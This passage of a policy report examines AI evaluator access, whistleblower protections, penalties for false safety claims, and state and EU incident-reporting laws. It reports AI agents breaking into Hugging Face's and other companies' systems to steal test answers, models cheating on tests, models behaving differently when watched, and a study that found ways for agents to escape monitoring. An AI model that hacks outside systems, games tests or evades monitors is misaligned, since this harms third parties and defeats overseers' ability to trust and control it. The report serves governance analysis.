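|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings across all the pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

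The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an accurate report. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases.

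A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They can't say which of their changes mattered most, though auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

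Gujarat's auditors were qualified, certified and formally independent, but this did little good while a factory could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Anyone judging an AI evaluator should therefore ask who chose it, who pays it, who can repeat its work, and what happens after a bad report. AI evaluations are harder to repeat. A college could measure a factory's chimney again ten days later with the same instruments, but nobody has a standard instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer, and a second evaluator would need the developer's permission to examine the model.

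### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to see mainly finished or nearly finished models. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had given several organisations early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such access isn't enough, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research is an evaluator and benefits from wider access, but its argument also fits Davis-Besse, where the danger came partly from how the owner ran the plant.

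In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

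Even narrow redactions can remove a lot of important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Ding's model of safety warnings suggests that this is a reasonable worry. But without that evidence, readers who didn't want to trust Anthropic had to trust METR instead. They could at least see which findings depended on redacted evidence, because METR had the right to say so.

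OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with Anthropic's, using the evaluators' announcements and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
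| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models and data | As above, with limits on using what employees say |
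| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | Six weeks with a handful of models | As above, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers working within OpenAI | Publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond what the two sides initially agreed. Transluce will publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't keep unfavorable findings from the people who oversee them.

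OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but doesn't pay it for the work. This removes one of the incentives that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but OpenAI still chose Transluce and can decide not to invite it back. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, and a harsh report might put that at risk. Goodfire has closer commercial ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

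The rule on conversations could matter more than the redactions. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but an employee's remark is often the first sign of something missing from the files, and OpenAI can refuse to confirm it. Apollo can then disclose the refusal publicly and explain how it limits its conclusions.

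Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, much as software makers get 90 days to fix a flaw. A delay makes sense for a weakness that outsiders could exploit, but makes less sense for a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules.

Many safety researchers said OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticises Anthropic's arrangement with METR, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside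 large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

Gyges is right about the lack of authority, though people with legal authority don't always use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time.

Evaluators without legal power have already found problems worth fixing. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has since begun monitoring all such runs for its most capable models. But OpenAI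 had invited the test, so we can't learn much from it about how a company would treat evaluators who found something it wanted to hide.

### Employees who contradict the company

An evaluator may spend six weeks at a company whose employees have known about a problem for years. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

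In 82 percent of the cases that named the employee who exposed the fraud, that person claimed to have lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. A US law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. The law is especially relevant to health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent elsewhere.

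These figures cover only discovered frauds, and the same economists later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds stay hidden. Fraud also leaves evidence in false accounts, whereas an engineer worried about a model may have only a disputed test result.

A company can also use financial pressure to keep its employees silent. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this, the company released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

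California's SB 53 protects some AI employees from retaliation when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

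The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors or an engineer on another team who discovers a danger, and it doesn't protect anyone for going to a newspaper. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but many dangerous things an AI company could do are legal.

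The narrow definition could make it less likely that anyone reports a false safety claim. Suppose 50 people at a company know that a claim is false, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 39 percent. If only five have protection and the others are too frightened to speak, the chance falls to 5 percent.

A federal law could cover more people. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would protect contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports of serious dangers to public safety even when the company had broken no law, and companies couldn't use contracts to make staff give up these rights. Transformer reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies couldn't dismiss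 these evaluators, which would address Gyges's complaint.

### Penalties for false statements

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check what they say. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. If a lie has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, which is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Damage to its reputation could deter it more.

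US securities law carries heavier penalties. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX, including in the statement of November 2018. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges. But the law protects investors rather than passengers, so a false statement breaks it only if it would matter to an investor.

Securities law is also more lenient toward silence than toward misleading half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake and one who tells them he had dessert. The plant with the sticking valve would tell a half-truth if it reported "no releases this year" to persuade investors that its tank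 was sound. If it said nothing about the tank, this rule wouldn't apply, though another law might require disclosure.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company can deceive customers by leaving something out, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

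In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the investigation had begun that summer and that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony later that month from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

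A subpoena lets investigators compare a company's public claims with its internal records without asking the company which files they may see, though it doesn't mean that the company has lied. The FTC's power is less useful against a danger that customers never encounter, such as an unreleased model escaping control inside a laboratory. Subpoenas could also lead AI companies to avoid writing reports that might end up in court, which is the lesson lawyers drew from the Capital One case.

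### Lying, omitting and not knowing

TEPCO falsified its inspection records, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. United's investigators neither lied nor withheld information when they concluded that the approach chart at Dulles was clear, because they believed it.

Penalties, repeat measurements and protected employees work best against lies, because somebody knows the truth and can reveal it. To uncover an omission, outsiders need to know what to ask for. A law can list what a company must disclose, and an evaluator who can choose which files to read may find something that nobody thought to put on the list. If the company doesn't know about a danger, neither approach will reveal it, and somebody has to do the missing research or run the missing test.

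Suppose 100 chemical plants claim that their tanks are safe, but 20 of them have bad tanks. At 4 of those 20 the managers are lying, at 6 they are leaving out a known fault, and at 10 they have no idea that anything is wrong. A perfect audit of honesty would stop the first two groups from making the claim. Of the 90 plants still making it, 10, or about 11 percent, would be dangerous, and the auditor would have certified all their managers as truthful.

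Penalties for lying can even make ignorance more attractive. SB 53 doesn't penalize false statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, developers might be afraid to say anything about an uncertain risk. But with it, a developer may be legally safer if it hasn't looked too closely at the risk, which is the problem Polinsky and Shavell identified with product tests.

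AI developers do not fully understand their own models. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or watched. A company could therefore report a reassuring test result accurately, have an evaluator confirm it, and still be wrong about how the model will behave in use.

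## What must AI developers disclose, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

No US law requires AI developers in general to tell anyone when a model behaves dangerously. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that many existing duties come from laws with other purposes. A publicly traded company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. If a model deceives its developer in a test, but no data leaks and investors have no reason to care, neither duty applies.

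California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover some of the remaining cases, and the European Union has its own rules. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. California officials concluded that the state's new law did not require a report.

### The rules in three states and the European Union

The table compares the main rules. The state columns follow the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois column uses the version the state senate passed. In Europe, many of the details are in a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)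 notes that they may use other methods instead.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
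| What companies publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report every year | Summaries where needed; the full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| What they must report | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; a catastrophe; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher risk of one | As in California | As in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
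| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who reads incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to other parts of government | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may do the same | The state's emergency agency and attorney general, who may do the same | The AI Office and national authorities |

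The three states define a reportable incident in the same words, so a developer can prepare much the same report for all of them, but an event outside California's definition is also outside the other two. New York's law is narrower in one respect: it applies only to models with some connection to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this limit could help the law survive a constitutional challenge, since companies might argue that California is regulating business in other states.

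Smaller developers have lighter duties. A start-up that trains a very large model must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but under all three laws, only companies with more than $500 million in revenue can be fined for failing to report. The EU can fine a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

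The public can't use freedom of information law to obtain incident reports from any of the three states. Each state will publish a yearly summary without names, California from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Confidentiality should make the reports franker, as experience in Danish aviation suggests. But leaving out names won't hide much in such a small industry. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. If California receives only one report in a year, readers may easily guess which company sent it, so officials may leave out the details that would make the summary useful.

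Other developers may learn no more about an incident than the public does. California's law lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't require them to warn other AI companies. A report like United's about the approach to Dulles could therefore reach the state but not other developers facing the same danger.

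### The logic of "trust but verify"

SB 53 followed a failed attempt at stricter regulation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the recommendations into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

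The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that the state lets AI companies design their own safety measures, subject to government checks, because the companies have much of the technical expertise. The law is also a response to the evidence dilemma, since companies' disclosures should help lawmakers write better rules later.

So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter a laboratory or examine a model.

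Illinois became the only US state to require independent audits of AI companies' safety practices when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). Auditors can see unredacted documents, and developers can't make auditors' pay depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules are sensible, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and nothing in the senate's text of the bill stops it from replacing a strict one. The audit also covers whether the company followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

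Companies write the promises that these laws enforce. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what goes into it and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to take appropriate steps is harder to break, and harder to check, than a promise to run a particular test before every release. New York tries to prevent this by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, words that California's law doesn't contain.

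According to *Trust but Verify*, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies to cover, and how to sort through incident reports. People who advise on these choices often move between the state and the industry. The report notes that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

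### What the companies publish

Large AI developers began publishing safety documents before any law required them to. In a safety framework, a company states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. A system card, published with a new model, describes how the company tested the model and what it found. SB 53 lets a system card serve as the report that must accompany each new model, provided it summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how far outsiders took part in those assessments.

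A risk report covers more than one set of test results and assesses how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe, given their abilities, the safeguards around them and the way the company uses them. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage work inside the company, which it judged very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, prefers risk reports to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he doubted that companies could show that the danger from very powerful AI was low if they built it within a few years, though competition would still push them to go ahead. A company that has to produce a safety case under those conditions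 will be tempted to stretch a weak argument to conclude that its system is safe enough. In a risk report, the company can instead put the risk of catastrophe at, say, 5 percent and give its evidence, so that others can dispute the estimate.

Supporters can reply that safety cases put the burden of proof on the company. A developer that fails to make its case has to stop, whereas one that honestly reports a 5 percent risk can carry on. But this is an advantage only if somebody can make the developer stop, and none of the three state laws lets officials block a model because it is dangerous. Until someone has that power, an honest estimate of the risk is more useful than an assurance of safety that the company was required to give.

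AI companies seem to have become less open shortly before SB 53 took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and companies in the index. The index also covers subjects such as training data, so a company could score well and still reveal little about its most dangerous models.

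In November 2025, a narrower check of how companies handle incidents, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found no information on how Google DeepMind would report a serious one. OpenAI, which would have a serious incident eight months later, said it had formal response plans, including some specifically for AI safety incidents.

### Who told whom about the Hugging Face breach

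Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed a significant breach of its systems and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it had traced the intrusion to its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities, and they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

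For five days, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked a company but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face published a long timeline on 27 July. The blogger harmoniousdiscourse wrote in *The Courtesy Regime* that the timeline read as if its writers wanted others to learn something. OpenAI's staff revealed more at a security conference in Las Vegas in early August, and the company published a technical report that month.

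Hugging Face, the victim, made the first public announcement. If it had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI to discover what its agents had done and to volunteer the news. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed what the public still didn't know in late July, including how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that took, how quickly it had alerted those affected, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Voluntary investigations later produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

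GovAI also reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

The EU AI Act's duties for advanced models dated from August 2025, but the European Commission only gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. If the breach counted as a serious incident under the Act, OpenAI had a duty to report it in July, although the Commission couldn't yet have punished it for staying silent. Harmoniousdiscourse argues instead that no law required either company to say anything, and says that the regulation came into force two weeks later, in August 2026.

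Other incidents also became public through means other than legally required reports. By mid-September, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and outside researchers had found more incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents. GovAI found that the public had learned of the recent cases only through researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

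### Why California's law did not cover it

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Developers must report a catastrophe caused by a model. They must also report losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), but only if someone is killed or injured as a result. This duty therefore doesn't cover the theft of even the most dangerous model if nobody has yet been hurt.

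The remaining category covers deception, and an event has to meet three conditions at once:

- The model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it happened demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face breach arguably met some of these conditions but probably not all. The agents had tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they might just have used every method available without trying to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, though not to produce an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet, because it is hard to prove that the theft of some test answers made a catastrophe materially more likely. California's definition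 of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

This definition requires a developer to know whether a model was being deceptive, and how dangerous that makes it, before it has to report, but those are the questions an investigation is supposed to answer. United's pilots didn't have to prove that the approach to Dulles would kill someone before they reported their mistake. If the airline had tried to judge that first, it would have judged wrongly.

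A wider definition would have helped officials more than the public. A qualifying report needs to contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. The report would have been confidential, so the public couldn't have obtained it by requesting it from the state, but OpenAI's voluntary announcement gave them a summary.

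California also receives information about unreleased models through its Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but each company decides how thorough its assessments are. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that has to report its assessments, but doesn't have to meet any minimum standard, has a reason to skip them or do them badly. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same problem with firms that would rather not test their products.

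They also criticise limits on how far state officials can share these summaries. SB 53 expressly lets California share incident reports with the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. New York's law covers both. A summary of a model's unexpected hacking ability would be more useful to a national security agency than to a state office that plans for earthquakes and fires.

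### Proposals to close the gap

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations:

- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
- Include incidents that happen during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Require more reliable ways to identify who is responsible for an AI agent.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
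- Try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
- Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

If the law had covered near misses and internal tests, it would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Wei and Heim define an incident this broadly, as any event that caused harm or could have. Better identification might have shortened the five days in which the public didn't know whose agent was responsible. Rules on preserving data would also help investigators. According to the EU's code, companies may overwrite or lose the relevant records before they realise that a serious incident has happened.

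Evidence from aviation supports a safe harbour, but its design would matter. Pilots trusted NASA's system because NASA couldn't punish them. Illinois, however, plans to send AI incident reports to its attorney general, who can also sue the developer for breaking the law. The EU's code offers a little reassurance by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal says in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

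GovAI's last recommendation deals with the kind of failure that preceded Three Mile Island. Neither the state laws nor the EU's rules require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry. AI companies compete much more fiercely than American power companies did in the 1980s, so they may not share these lessons unless required to.

Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on how much officials would learn from an event. A developer would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of its safeguards. If writing a full report would interfere with responding to the incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and add the details later. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, and to change the reporting rules as some kinds of incident become familiar,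 because a failure that has already been reported many times may not need another report.

On 21 August, OpenAI also asked California for stronger rules that would require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. But OpenAI had supported the Illinois law before the breach. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, reports that OpenAI described that law as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country.

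Some observers suspected that OpenAI wanted to hold back its competitors. The company said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering and caused great cost and delay. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that competitors might be less able to absorb such costs. The proposal could also improve OpenAI's reputation with regulators and investors after the breach.

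This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad. A company that has slowed down to make its tests safer loses ground to rivals that haven't, so it has a selfish reason to want the same rules for everyone, but a company that sincerely wanted safer development would also ask for them. Whom the rules would cover matters more. Rules that applied only above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would mainly affect OpenAI's large competitors, while start-ups would have a stronger complaint if the rules applied to every developer of a frontier model.

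California has also used a subpoena to get information. A subpoena can give officials documents that a short incident report would leave out, and it doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. But officials have to know that something has happened before they can ask about it, so subpoenas can't replace routine reports.

### The case for narrow rules

The Frontier Model Forum's preference for narrow definitions looks less convincing after the Hugging Face breach, but there is still a practical argument that broad ones would give officials too many reports to review carefully. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If a developer ran a million automated tests a month and a model tried to cheat in one of every thousand, a rule that counted each attempt as a near miss would produce 1,000 reports a month. At one hour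 per report, a single company would keep about six officials busy full time, and they could easily overlook an important report among the rest.

A narrower rule could cover only cases in which a model gets into another organisation's computer systems without permission. That would include the Hugging Face breach and the three hacks that Anthropic disclosed, but leave out a model that cheats on a test without affecting anyone else. Officials could still accept voluntary reports of unusual events that didn't fit the definition, as the National Academy of Engineering recommends.

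A stronger argument for caution is that broad rules could discourage dangerous but useful tests. OpenAI discovered what its agents would do because it was measuring their ability to hack, which governments want developers to do. If each alarming result brings a report, an investigation and bad publicity, a company may choose easier tests. Compulsory tests, with a safe harbour for what they reveal, would make that less likely. The safe harbour shouldn't excuse a developer from compensating a company that its agents have attacked, just as aviation's doesn't cover accidents.

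Narrow rules also had a better chance of becoming law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state and international AI rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had passed. Wiener thinks Newsom made a mistake by vetoing the stricter bill. But SB 53 created a reporting office and legal definitions that lawmakers can now amend, whereas the veto had left California with no such law.

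### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that Obernolte and Trahan took the main provisions from a 269-page discussion draft they had released seven weeks earlier, so the Hugging Face breach can't have been the original reason for the bill.

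*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals made by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft on embedded government evaluators, would take 18 months to start.

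None of the three would override stronger state laws, but California and New York can let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of state ones if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of every report. The Illinois bill, as the state senate passed it, would accept federal rules only if they also required independent audits.
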